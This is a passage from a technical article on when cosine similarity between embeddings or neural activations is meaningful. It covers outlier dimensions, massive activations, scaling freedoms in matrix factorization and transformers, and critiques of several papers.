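After the repairs, the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. At least for single words, the measure had mostly caused their earlier poor scores. Researchers had taken those scores as a sign that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token and lose general information about meaning.

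### When standardization amplifies noise

Standardization gives every coordinate the same variance, whether or not it carries information. Suppose 100 of 768 coordinates carry a signal with standard deviation 1, and the other 668 carry only noise with standard deviation 0.001. Two paraphrases that agree in all the signal coordinates have a cosine of almost 1. Standardization enlarges the noise a thousandfold, and the cosine falls to about 100/768 = 0.13.

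Unrelated inputs also score closer to zero after standardization, so the paraphrases lose less separation from them than the drop in cosine suggests. The cosines of unrelated inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 before standardization, when only 100 coordinates matter, and 0.036 after. The paraphrases go from 10 standard deviations above chance to 3.6, so they are still detectable but much easier to confuse with other pairs in a large search.

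Lopez Fune's concern that standardized cosines cluster near zero is justified here, because the paraphrases' score shrinks faster than the spread of the unrelated pairs' scores.

Standardization can also turn a rarely active coordinate into an outlier dimension on the inputs where it is active. If a neuron outputs 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.01, so standardization turns that 1 into 100. The other 767 standardized coordinates together have a norm of about 28. Adding a small constant to each σᵢ, or leaving out coordinates with almost no variance, limits both problems.

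### Recent embedding models

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how far the problem extends to newer models by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn a sentence into a vector. Some were plain language models, such as GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, and others were trained further to place similar sentences close together. He scored each measure by the rank correlation between its values and the correct labels on seven datasets of sentence pairs.

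He then calculated the share of total variance held by each model's largest coordinate. It was 41% in GPT-2, 15.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, 3.2% in Mistral-7B and 0.2% in BGE-large, a model trained for search. The best alternative measure tended to improve more on cosine in models where this share was larger. The correlation was 0.95 across the 19 models and 0.91 without GPT-2.

In the nine models whose largest coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, cosine averaged 0.324. Rank correlation scored 0.053 higher, Euclidean distance 0.006 lower and the dot product 0.152 lower. In the other ten models, the best alternative scored only 0.001 higher than cosine. Pearson correlation gave practically the same results as cosine in every model.

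A high average cosine between random sentences doesn't by itself damage the ranking, though Parupudi explains cosine's failure partly by the average of 0.996 in GPT-2. In his own results, cosine does well in multilingual-E5-large, where random pairs average 0.707 and the largest coordinate has 0.2% of the variance. It loses to rank correlation and similar measures in Qwen2.5-7B, where random pairs average only 0.572. Across all the models, the average cosine had a correlation of 0.69 with the gain from switching to those measures, and predicted it less well than the largest coordinate's share of the variance did.

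In the nine affected models, removing the top ten principal components helped more than changing the measure. It raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417, whereas switching to the best alternative raised it to about 0.379. The removal also shrank the alternatives' advantage over cosine from 0.055 to about 0.007. Removing ten random directions left that advantage at 0.049, so the gain came from removing those particular components. In the other ten models, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because those directions carried meaning.

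The results for GPT-2 seem to conflict with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that component removal didn't help GPT-2's last layer. Parupudi's sentence vectors average over all the tokens in a sentence, while the earlier test averaged single words over many contexts, and the directions that vary most may differ between the two. He didn't test standardization, so we can't tell from his experiment which repair is better.

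### Very large activations at particular tokens

Some outlier dimensions are extreme only at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write enormous values into a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the values appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers. The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions.

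Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, checked 24 recent open models. They counted an activation as massive if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median size of the coordinates in the same vector. Twenty of the models had at least one. The largest values they list differ greatly between models:

| Model | Largest activation |
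|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 |
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 |

In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the largest values build up gradually and often peak in late layers rather than middle ones, so the rise and fall that Sun and colleagues describe may not apply to every model family.

Two tokens with the same massive activation have a cosine similarity close to 1. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves a general version of this for image models: if two vectors share one coordinate of size C, their cosine approaches 1 as C grows. In Qwen3-8B, the vector containing the value 17,664 has a median coordinate size of about 3. If its other 4,095 coordinates are typically around 5, their combined norm is about 320. Two such vectors would have a cosine above 0.999 even if their other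 coordinates were unrelated.

The cosine between such a vector and an ordinary activation x is close to xᵢ/‖x‖, up to sign, where i is the coordinate with the massive activation. It gives almost no information about the rest of x. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is about 17,700 whatever x represents.

These tokens can also make standardization work badly for all the others. Suppose one token in 100 has the value 17,664 in some coordinate, and the rest have values around 0 that vary by about 5. The coordinate's standard deviation over all tokens is then about 1,760. After standardization, the ordinary tokens vary by only about 0.003 in that coordinate, so it has almost no effect on comparisons between them. Excluding the extreme tokens before calculating means and standard deviations avoids this.

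Whether a sample includes these tokens may explain a disagreement between papers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, in line with Chen and colleagues. It found maximums of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, although Sun and colleagues list that model among those with massive activations. A sample of ordinary words could easily miss these activations if they occur only at the first token. In models where *Model Internal Sleuthing* found very large values, one or two principal components were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance at the affected layers, while models without such values needed hundreds.

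*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and found that the variance in each was concentrated in the fewest directions in the middle layers. Massive activations would produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't isolate their effect. Researchers often study meaning in the middle layers, so the check matters most there.

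It is still unclear whether models need massive activations. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalization, without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the models rebuilt the same kind of outlier inside it. The paper interprets this as evidence that the outliers have a function. Both results could be true if a different normalization makes that function unnecessary. Massive activations hardly vary with the text, so they can have a function and still carry little information about meaning.

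### A study where standardizing changed little

Outlier dimensions don't affect every analysis. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied how language models represent words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. They split each word's average activation in each class into a part for the word, a part for the class and an interaction, which is whatever is specific to that word in that class. Before the split, they divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, citing Timkey and van Schijndel. They then repeated the analysis at the last layer without this scaling.

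Standardizing changed the interaction's share of the squared length by at most 0.004 in any of the six models. It hardly changed the other results in the three models trained on a small, child-oriented body of text, but it made more difference in the three Pythia models. In Pythia-1.4B, the class part's share was 0.086 with standardization and 0.124 without. The fraction of the word part that lay along the class direction was tiny in both cases, but about four times as large without standardization (0.0234 against 0.0055).

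The analysis was probably less affected by outlier dimensions than a comparison of raw cosines would be, because it subtracts the overall mean, which removes large constant coordinates, and because few of the words would have been first tokens. But it measures shares of squared length instead of ranking pairs, so a researcher who ranks pairs by cosine in the same models would still need to compare the rankings with and without standardization.

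## Why cosine can be arbitrary in embeddings trained on dot products

Standardization changes the scale of each coordinate after training, but in some models training doesn't determine those scales at all. A common example is a recommender system that learns an embedding (a vector) for each user and each item, and predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of the two. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that embeddings that give exactly the same predictions can have very different cosines between items. Steck told TechTalks that the work began when an internal research project at Netflix gave inconsistent results (*Netflix study shows limits of cosine similarity in embedding models*).

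### Matrix factorization

The data form a table X with one row per user and one column per item. An entry might be 1 if the user watched the film and 0 otherwise. Matrix factorization approximates this table with the help of two narrower ones, A and B, which have one row per item and k columns each:

X ≈ XABᵀ

A user's embedding is a row of XA, which is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has consumed. An item's embedding is a row of B. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings.

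Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. One applies to the product of the two tables:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The other applies to the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In linear models, the product penalty is equivalent to dropout, which hides random parts of the input during training. Steck and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with the product penalty predicted held-out data better than models trained with separate penalties.

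### Stretching the items and shrinking the users

Take two items, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of both items by 3 and divide the user's first coordinate by 3, the predictions don't change. The same works for the second coordinate:

| Items | User | Predictions | Item cosine | Item dot product | Item distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
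| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 | −8 | 6 |

The two items are unrelated, similar or nearly opposite by cosine, depending on a choice that makes no difference to what the model predicts.

In general, let D be a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each coordinate by its own non-zero number. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged:

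(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

With the product penalty, the whole training loss depends only on ABᵀ, so it is the same for every D. But the dot products between items are the entries of BD⁻²Bᵀ, which depend on D.

Steck and colleagues write that the dot products of the learned embeddings are unique even though the cosines aren't, but this is true only of dot products between a user and an item. As the table shows, the dot product of two items can change from 0 to 8 or −8, and their distance from 2 to 6. Switching from cosine to dot product or Euclidean distance therefore doesn't help when comparing items.

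The cosine between a user and an item also depends on D, but only through the lengths of the two vectors. In the example, the user's cosine with the first item is 0.95, 0.79 or 0.47, depending on D. The two items always have equal lengths, so cosine ranks them in the same order for the user each time. A stretch that lengthens some items more than others can change the ranking.

Mu, Yang and Zheng had already made the same argument about word embeddings in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (2018). Word2vec learns one vector for each word and another for each word as context, and its loss depends only on dot products between the two kinds. One can therefore apply any invertible matrix to the word vectors and keep the loss the same by compensating in the context vectors. In their example, the word vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), which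 raises their cosine from 0 to 0.99.

*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) counts the free parameters this leaves. Apart from rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which don't affect cosines, embeddings with d coordinates have d(d + 1)/2 − 1 free parameters that do affect them. For d = 300, a common size for word vectors, that is 45,149.

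### A solution in which no two items are similar

Steck and colleagues derived their most striking result for the case where the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items. The derivation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the data as X = UΣVᵀ. Each column of V is a pattern of items that tend to occur together (or apart), and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength σᵢ of each pattern. With the product penalty, the best solution is

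ABᵀ = VFVᵀ, where F is diagonal with entries fᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

So the model keeps strong patterns almost intact and shrinks weak ones. The loss doesn't determine how to divide F between A and B. One permissible choice is A = VF and B = V. With as many coordinates as items, V is a square matrix whose rows all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The table of item cosines is then

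VVᵀ = I

which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every item is similar to itself and to nothing else, whatever the data.

Another permissible choice is A = V and B = VF. The user embeddings are then XV, a rotated copy of the raw data, so the cosines between users are the same as in the raw data. The cosines between items are no longer zero.

A tiny data set makes the problem concrete. Suppose there are six users and two items. Four users took both items, one took only the first, and one took only the second. The columns of V are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with strengths of 3 and 1. With λ = 1, the entries of F are 0.9 and 0.5. For each way of dividing F, the item cosine is:

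| Item embeddings | Item cosine |
|---|---|
| V | 0 |
| V√F | 0.29 |
| VF | 0.53 |

The predictions are identical in all three rows. A user who took both items gets a score of 0.9 for each, and a user who took only the first gets 0.7 for it and 0.2 for the second. Other choices of D can produce any item cosine between −1 and 1. In the raw data, the cosine between the two item columns is 0.8.

Real embeddings have far fewer coordinates than items, so the items can't all be at right angles to each other, which would be the most extreme outcome. In 50 dimensions, at most 50 vectors can be. For 1,000 items in 50 dimensions, the root mean square of the cosines between them is at least about 0.14, however we arrange them. But D can still change which items are neighbours.

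### The simulation

Steck and colleagues illustrated the low-rank case with simulated data, because they knew of no good way to measure semantic similarity in real data. They assigned 1,000 items at random to 5 clusters, and item popularity followed a power law. They generated choices for 20,000 users, each with their own preferences among the clusters. If cosine measures similarity well, items from the same cluster should have high cosines with each other.

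Steck and colleagues trained embeddings with 50 coordinates, using λ = 10,000 for the product penalty and λ = 100 for the separate penalties. For the product penalty, they computed the item cosines under three choices of D and plotted them next to the true clusters and the cosines from the separate penalties. The plots looked very different, even though they had avoided extreme values of D.

The simulation confirms that the choice of D matters with 50 coordinates, but it doesn't measure how badly cosine performs. The comparison is by eye, even though the true clusters were known. One could have computed how often a pair from the same cluster gets a higher cosine than a pair from different clusters, and checked whether any choice of D does well on this test.

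It also doesn't show which D a typical training run would reach, because Steck and colleagues started from the exact solution and chose the scales themselves. If we instead train A and B by gradient descent with very small steps, and the loss depends only on ABᵀ, then AᵀA and BᵀB change by equal amounts at every step. When both start near zero, they stay nearly equal, and F ends up divided evenly between A and B. In the six-user example, repeated runs would all give an item cosine of about 0.29. Adaptive optimizers and large starting values may not preserve this balance. The cosine is therefore "arbitrary" in the sense that the loss doesn't determine it, even if every run gives the same value.

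Carrington and colleagues found some evidence that trained embeddings are better than a random choice among equivalent ones. They stretched the 300 axes of published GloVe word vectors by random amounts, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the cosines from each version with human similarity ratings. Agreement with the ratings varied widely. The original vectors scored near the top, although some of the stretched versions did better.

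Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers may use different kinds of regularization. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) extends the argument to hidden layers.

### What separate penalties fix

With separate penalties, stretching an axis has a cost. Take one coordinate, and let P be the sum of its squares over all users and Q the sum over all items. Multiplying the items' coordinate by s divides the users' coordinate by s, so the penalty becomes

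λ(P/s² + Qs²)

This penalty is smallest when s⁴ = P/Q, which makes the two sums equal. Any other stretch gives a larger penalty, except the same stretch with its sign flipped. In the example with items (1, 1) and (1, −1), the three versions have penalties of 9λ, 21.4λ and 24.1λ, so their training losses now differ.

Mu and colleagues proved the general version for word2vec. If the word vectors and context vectors are penalized equally, and each set spans all d dimensions, the only matrices that turn one best solution into another are rotations and reflections, which change none of the three measures. In preliminary experiments, the penalized model also did consistently better on word analogies, though a penalty can improve results just by reducing overfitting.

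Steck and colleagues are careful to say that a unique cosine may still not be the best measure of meaning. The six-user example shows why. With separate penalties, the formula in their paper gives an item cosine of

((3 − λ) − (1 − λ)) / ((3 − λ) + (1 − λ)) = 1 / (2 − λ)

for λ between 0 and 1. The cosine is about 0.5 when λ is tiny and 0.67 when λ = 0.5. From λ = 1 until λ reaches 3, it is exactly 1, because the penalty removes the weaker pattern and the items become indistinguishable. Each λ gives one answer, but someone who chose λ to get good predictions has also set the similarity of the items without meaning to.

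Different values of λ give different models, which may reasonably have different similarities. Even at a fixed λ, though, a seemingly minor change to the penalty can alter the cosine much more than the predictions. Suppose we penalize the table A through ‖A‖² instead of the users' embeddings through ‖XA‖². The solution is again unique up to rotation. At λ = 0.1, the item cosine is 0.05 with this penalty and 0.53 with the original one, while no predicted score differs by more than about 0.02.

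Carrington and colleagues tried another way to get unique cosines. They transformed the word vectors so that the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal average squares, which is much like standardizing after a rotation. This leaves only rotations and reflections free. They then measured the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings on two sets of word pairs, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999:

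| Embedding and test | Original | Transformed | Axis scales tuned on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| word2vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| word2vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The transformation helped in three cases and hurt in one, so making the cosines unique doesn't reliably bring them closer to human judgment. If the embeddings had as many coordinates as there are words, the transformation would give every pair of different words a cosine of 0, as in the solution with B = V.

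For the last column, Carrington and colleagues searched for the 300 axis scales that gave the best score. They fitted and tested the scales on the same few hundred pairs, so the gains overstate what tuning could achieve on new words. Still, the gains show that stretching the axes can change a model's measured quality by more than 0.1 without affecting its training objective. A comparison between two word-embedding methods could therefore partly reflect which equivalent solution each happened to reach. Some researchers had already been raising the singular values to a tuned power before comparing words. Carrington and colleagues point out that this searches only one line through the equivalent solutions, and completely arbitrary axis scales did about as well in their tests.

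### The remedies that Steck and colleagues propose

Steck and colleagues suggest computing cosines in the original data space rather than between embeddings. The rows of XABᵀ are smoothed versions of the users' rows in the data, and their cosines don't depend on D because D cancels in the product. The columns can be used in the same way to compare items.

In the six-user example, the two separate penalties that gave item cosines of 0.53 and 0.05 at λ = 0.1 give 0.82 and 0.83 between the columns of XABᵀ. Two models that predict nearly the same scores now also give nearly the same item similarity. One drawback is that each item's vector has one coordinate per user, or 20,000 in the simulation. Another is that popular items may seem similar just because many people choose them.

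They also suggest correcting for popularity before or during training rather than dividing by norms afterward. One can standardize the columns of the data, give popular items less weight, or change how often the model sees each item as a negative example. Word2vec, for instance, draws negative examples in proportion to a word's frequency raised to the power 3/4. These steps may well improve the similarities, but none of them determines D by itself. They change which product ABᵀ the model learns, but if the loss still depends only on that product, the axes can still be rescaled arbitrarily.

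They also suggest training the model directly on cosine similarity. Steck advised readers of TechTalks to check the similarities by hand as well as calculate metrics. He said the main problem is the embeddings, not cosine itself.

### Does training on the unit sphere solve the problem?

Bouhsine accepts the result of Steck and colleagues for models trained on raw dot products but objects to a general warning against cosine. He argues that if training requires every item embedding to have length 1, the axes cannot be rescaled freely, because stretching them would push some items off the unit sphere.

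He stresses that normalizing after training doesn't help. In the earlier example, dividing (3, 1) and (3, −1) by their lengths leaves their cosine at 0.8. He says that CLIP (which matches images with captions), the image model SimCLR, face recognition systems such as ArcFace, and sentence-transformers all normalize during training, and he considers them safe. He concedes that the problem is real for deep networks in which batch normalization, dropout and weight decay each affect the scales.

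His proof has a gap, however. If we multiply coordinate i by sᵢ, an item b of length 1 keeps its length when

(s₁² − 1)b₁² + … + (s_k² − 1)b_k² = 0

Positive and negative terms can cancel, so Bouhsine is wrong to conclude that each term must be zero and that an item can therefore have no weight on any axis that the stretch changes. For example, suppose the items are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and we multiply the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5. The squared length of each item is then (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so both are still on the sphere, but their cosine rises from 0 to (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If we apply the inverse scaling to the users, every prediction stays the same.

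Bouhsine's formal result constrains only the items, whereas models such as CLIP normalize both sides. Normalizing both sides still doesn't determine the cosine between two items or between two users. Suppose the two items lie at 45 degrees above and below the horizontal axis, as here, and two users lie at 30 degrees above and below it. The same stretch moves the items to ±30 degrees, and its inverse moves the users to ±45 degrees. All four vectors still have length 1, and the angle between each user and each item is still 15 or 75 degrees, but the items' cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5 and the users' cosine has fallen from 0.5 to 0.

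The counterexample depends on having very few vectors in special positions. Adding an item at (1, 0) is enough to rule the stretch out, since its length would become √1.5. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, include the missing condition: unit lengths force a linear map to preserve angles only if the vectors are diverse enough. The number required follows from the algebra. A linear map M preserves the length of b when

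bᵀ(MᵀM − I)b = 0

The matrix in brackets is symmetric, so it has k(k + 1)/2 independent entries, and each item gives one equation. We need at least that many sufficiently varied items to force MᵀM = I, meaning M is a rotation or reflection. If M can only stretch the existing axes, k varied items can be enough.

With k = 50, the required number is 1,275. The simulation by Steck and colleagues had only 1,000 items, so normalizing its item embeddings to length 1 would still have left some freedom. Normalizing the 20,000 user embeddings too would almost certainly have removed that freedom. A model with 512 coordinates needs at least 131,328 varied vectors, which is few for a system trained on images and captions from the internet. Bouhsine's conclusion is therefore plausible for large models of this kind, though his theorem as stated is false.

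Gupta and colleagues compared independently trained image-text models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families. After they subtracted the means, a single rotation or reflection approximately aligned one model's image embeddings with another's, and the same transformation also aligned the text embeddings. This is some evidence that training does not leave the axes free to stretch, since stretching would probably make separately trained models differ by more than a rotation or reflection. It is weaker evidence about uncentered cosines, because the match required subtracting the means.

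Bouhsine also wrongly states that applying D = diag(d, 1/d) to two item vectors preserves their dot product. With d = 2, the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and their dot product changes from 0 to 3.75. The dot product is preserved only when one vector is multiplied by D and the other by D⁻¹, as happens with an item and a user. His suggestion to use the dot product directly therefore works for recommending items to users but not for finding similar items.

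He also proposes a general principle that the training objective and the similarity measure should match. As he formally words it, the principle seems to allow objectives that are invariant to changes in the embeddings that alter the similarity, which is the fault he identifies in the product penalty. His explanation supports a better version, in which any change to the embeddings that leaves the training loss the same should also leave the similarity the same. A measure that passes this test gives a definite value, but that value can still be misleading.

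Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) show in *The Loss Is Not Enough* how this can happen even on the unit sphere. They studied contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs, such as two altered copies of a photograph, embeddings with a high cosine similarity, and unrelated inputs embeddings with a low one. Their theory treats the true factors behind each input, such as an object's shape and colour, as a point on a sphere. They ask whether the learned embeddings reproduce the angles between these points.

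Every embedding with the lowest possible loss preserves all the angles if the related pairs vary enough. This means that, starting from any input, the procedure that generates related inputs must have some chance of reaching every region of the sphere where inputs occur. The result also depends on the paper's other assumptions, which include evenly spread factors and related pairs that become rarer with distance.

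Real training pairs often lack this variety. For example, cropping and recolouring a photograph of a cat never produces a photograph of a dog. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that with restricted pairs, an embedding that distorts the angles can have a strictly lower loss than any embedding that preserves them. This result holds in the limit of unlimited negative examples, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. They also derived a corrected loss that makes angle-preserving embeddings optimal, but some distorted embeddings can be optimal too. Which one the network learns then depends partly on its architecture, and their experiments on synthetic data and small photographs were consistent with this.

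## Which rescalings leave a neural network unchanged

The stretching argument for users and items assumes that the model uses their vectors only in dot products. In a deep network, normalization steps and non-linear functions come between most of the linear steps, so many such stretches would change the network's output. How arbitrary a cosine between hidden activations is therefore depends on where in the network they come from.

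### A matrix before the read-out

Cain considers a layer that outputs an activation vector h, followed by a layer that computes Wh. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ gives the same result, because D cancels as it did for users and items. The cosine of two activations u and v, however, becomes

uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), with G = DᵀD

He applied such a matrix just before the final classifier of two small trained networks, one that recognized handwritten digits (the Digits dataset) and one that sorted photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). All predictions stayed the same, and no logit changed by more than a few hundred-thousandths. The cosine between two activations changed by 0.133 on average for Digits and by 0.050 for CIFAR-10. He also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number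 on at least one, was 0.72 in both networks.

Cain interprets 0.72 as meaning that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed, which is too high. Two lists of ten with m neighbours in common contain 20 − m distinct neighbours, so an overlap of m/(20 − m) = 0.72 gives m ≈ 8.4, which means about 16% changed.

Cosine similarities change more as the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, increases. If the ratio is 1, D is a rotation, possibly with a uniform scaling, and the cosines don't change. With a ratio of 20 in the CIFAR-10 network, the average change in cosine was 0.08, the overlap fell to 0.63, and 37% of activations had a different nearest neighbour.

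The algebra guarantees identical predictions, so the experiments only measure how much cosine similarities change under the matrices Cain chose. They don't show that two training runs would differ by such a matrix. The claim that activations are defined only up to an invertible matrix also has a problem when the layer that outputs h uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the activation (1, 0) clockwise by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), which no ReLU layer can output, whatever its weights. The changed network has an extra linear layer, so its architecture differs from the original's.

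Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask the narrower question of which changes to a network's own weights leave its function the same, and what those changes do to the vectors at a given site. If a similarity score differs between two settings of the weights that compute the same function, it describes the weights and not the function. They work this out for queries and keys. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table:

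| Vectors | Changes that leave the output the same | Is cosine fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | One rotation or reflection and one scale for the whole model | Yes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | The same, if the all-ones direction stays in place, plus any amount of that direction | After subtracting each vector's own average |
| Normalized vectors, after the learned scales γ | A separate factor for each axis | No |
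| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries and keys with rotary position encoding | A separate scale and rotation for each pair of coordinates | No |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible matrix | No |
| ReLU neurons | A separate positive factor for each neuron | After dividing each neuron by its standard deviation |
| Output weights of tokens, RMSNorm | One shared shift and a separate factor for each axis | After multiplying by γ and centering |

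### The residual stream

Take a transformer with RMSNorm and move the learned scales γ into the weights that read the normalized vectors. Now multiply everything that enters the residual stream by cQ, where c is a positive number and Q is a rotation or reflection. This means changing the token embeddings and the output weights of every attention and MLP block. Since RMS(cQx) = c · RMS(x),

cQx / RMS(cQx) = Q · x / RMS(x)

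The normalization removes c, and multiplying the reading weights by Qᵀ removes Q. (The tiny constant ε makes this slightly inexact, unless we also multiply ε by c².)

Stretching a single axis changes a network that normalizes its activations. If we double the first coordinate, (3, 4) becomes (6, 4) and its norm rises from 5 to 7.2, but (0, 5) is unchanged. If we then halve the weights on the first coordinate to compensate, the first vector is 31% too short after normalization and the second is correct. No fixed set of weights can correct both. As with unit-length embeddings, this argument holds only if the activations vary enough.

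In an RMSNorm model, rescaling the residual stream by a factor c doesn't change the cosine of two residual-stream vectors. It changes distances and dot products, but not their rankings. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so c has to be the same at every layer. Rescaling therefore also preserves the ratio of the norms at two layers of one model. It can change the ratio of the norms in two different models, because each model can be rescaled separately.

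Cosine similarity can be a poor measure even when it is the same in every equivalent version of a model. In an RMSNorm model, for example, two tokens with the same massive activation have a cosine close to 1 in every version.

Rotation also affects two of the repairs for outlier dimensions, standardization and rank correlation, because both depend on the axes. A rotated copy of a model would make the same predictions, but these repairs might no longer help. Suppose one coordinate is ±10, another is independently ±1, and we rotate the plane by 45 degrees. Both new coordinates have the same standard deviation, so standardization only rescales the vectors and the direction with the large variance still dominates. Removing principal components still works after a rotation, because the components rotate with the data. Standardization and rank correlation worked well in Timkey and van Schijndel's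 tests, presumably because training had concentrated the large values in a few coordinates.

LayerNorm first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so adding a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to the vector doesn't change the output. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) have a cosine of 0. Adding (5, 5, 5) to both gives (6, 4, 5) and (6, 6, 3), which have a cosine of 0.95 but the same LayerNorm outputs as before. Subtracting the dataset mean removes the shift only if it is the same for every token, and we could add a different multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to each token's embedding. Pearson correlation removes the shift in either case because it subtracts each vector's own average.

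It also matters whether "the activation" means the residual stream or a block's normalized input. Once the normalized vector is multiplied by γ, the scale of each axis is arbitrary, because we can double one entry of γ and halve the weights that multiply that coordinate without changing the network's output. Comparing the vectors before multiplying by γ avoids this problem.

### Queries, keys and values

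An attention head computes a score q·k for each query q and key k. If we multiply the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by the inverse of its transpose, Λ⁻ᵀ, every score stays the same. The vectors for users and items could be rescaled in the same way. Cosines, Euclidean distances and dot products between keys can therefore take very different values in equivalent models.

Many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each pair of coordinates in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position. A change to the queries and keys then leaves the network unchanged only if it commutes with all these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that each pair can still be scaled and rotated separately, provided the pairs turn at different speeds. Keys with 64 coordinates therefore allow 32 scales and 32 angles. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1,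 0) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first pair in the keys and dividing it by three in the queries leaves the network unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.8.

Some models also normalize queries and keys before taking their dot product. Rescalings that leave the network unchanged then can't alter their cosines before the normalization step multiplies by its learned scales. They can alter the cosines after that multiplication, because smaller key scales can offset larger query scales.

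Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting some of a model's stored keys, which it selects by their cosines with each other. In two equivalent models, the method could delete different tokens. They propose a distance that avoids this:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ

This equals the average of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)² over the queries, which is the mean squared change in score from replacing one key with the other. It depends only on scores, so Λ has no effect on it. For example, if all queries in a head lie along the first axis, the keys (1, 5) and (1, −5) are at distance 0 and interchangeable, though their cosine similarity is −0.92.

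The distance counts a change in a key's score even if the key receives almost no attention either way. It also does not account for the values, the vectors that carry a token's content once the head has attended to it, so two keys could be interchangeable while their tokens contribute different content.

The keys of a single trained model have definite cosines, and Yao and colleagues accept that these are facts about that model. They ask for evidence that the cosines are stable across random seeds and training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, and its success is some evidence that the cosines of trained keys are more useful than the algebra guarantees.

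A head's value vectors can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the network, even with rotary encoding, because the head only averages them and multiplies the result by its output weights, which can undo the change. Comparing the values after they are multiplied by the output weights avoids this ambiguity, since the results are vectors in the residual stream. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare whole heads in a related way. They take the subspace of the residual stream that a head reads from or writes to, and sum the squared cosines of the angles between two such subspaces. Changing coordinates inside a head doesn't change these subspaces. In GPT-2 small, this measure reproduced the known interactions between heads on a language task more clearly than an earlier score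 based on the size of the weights.

### Neurons

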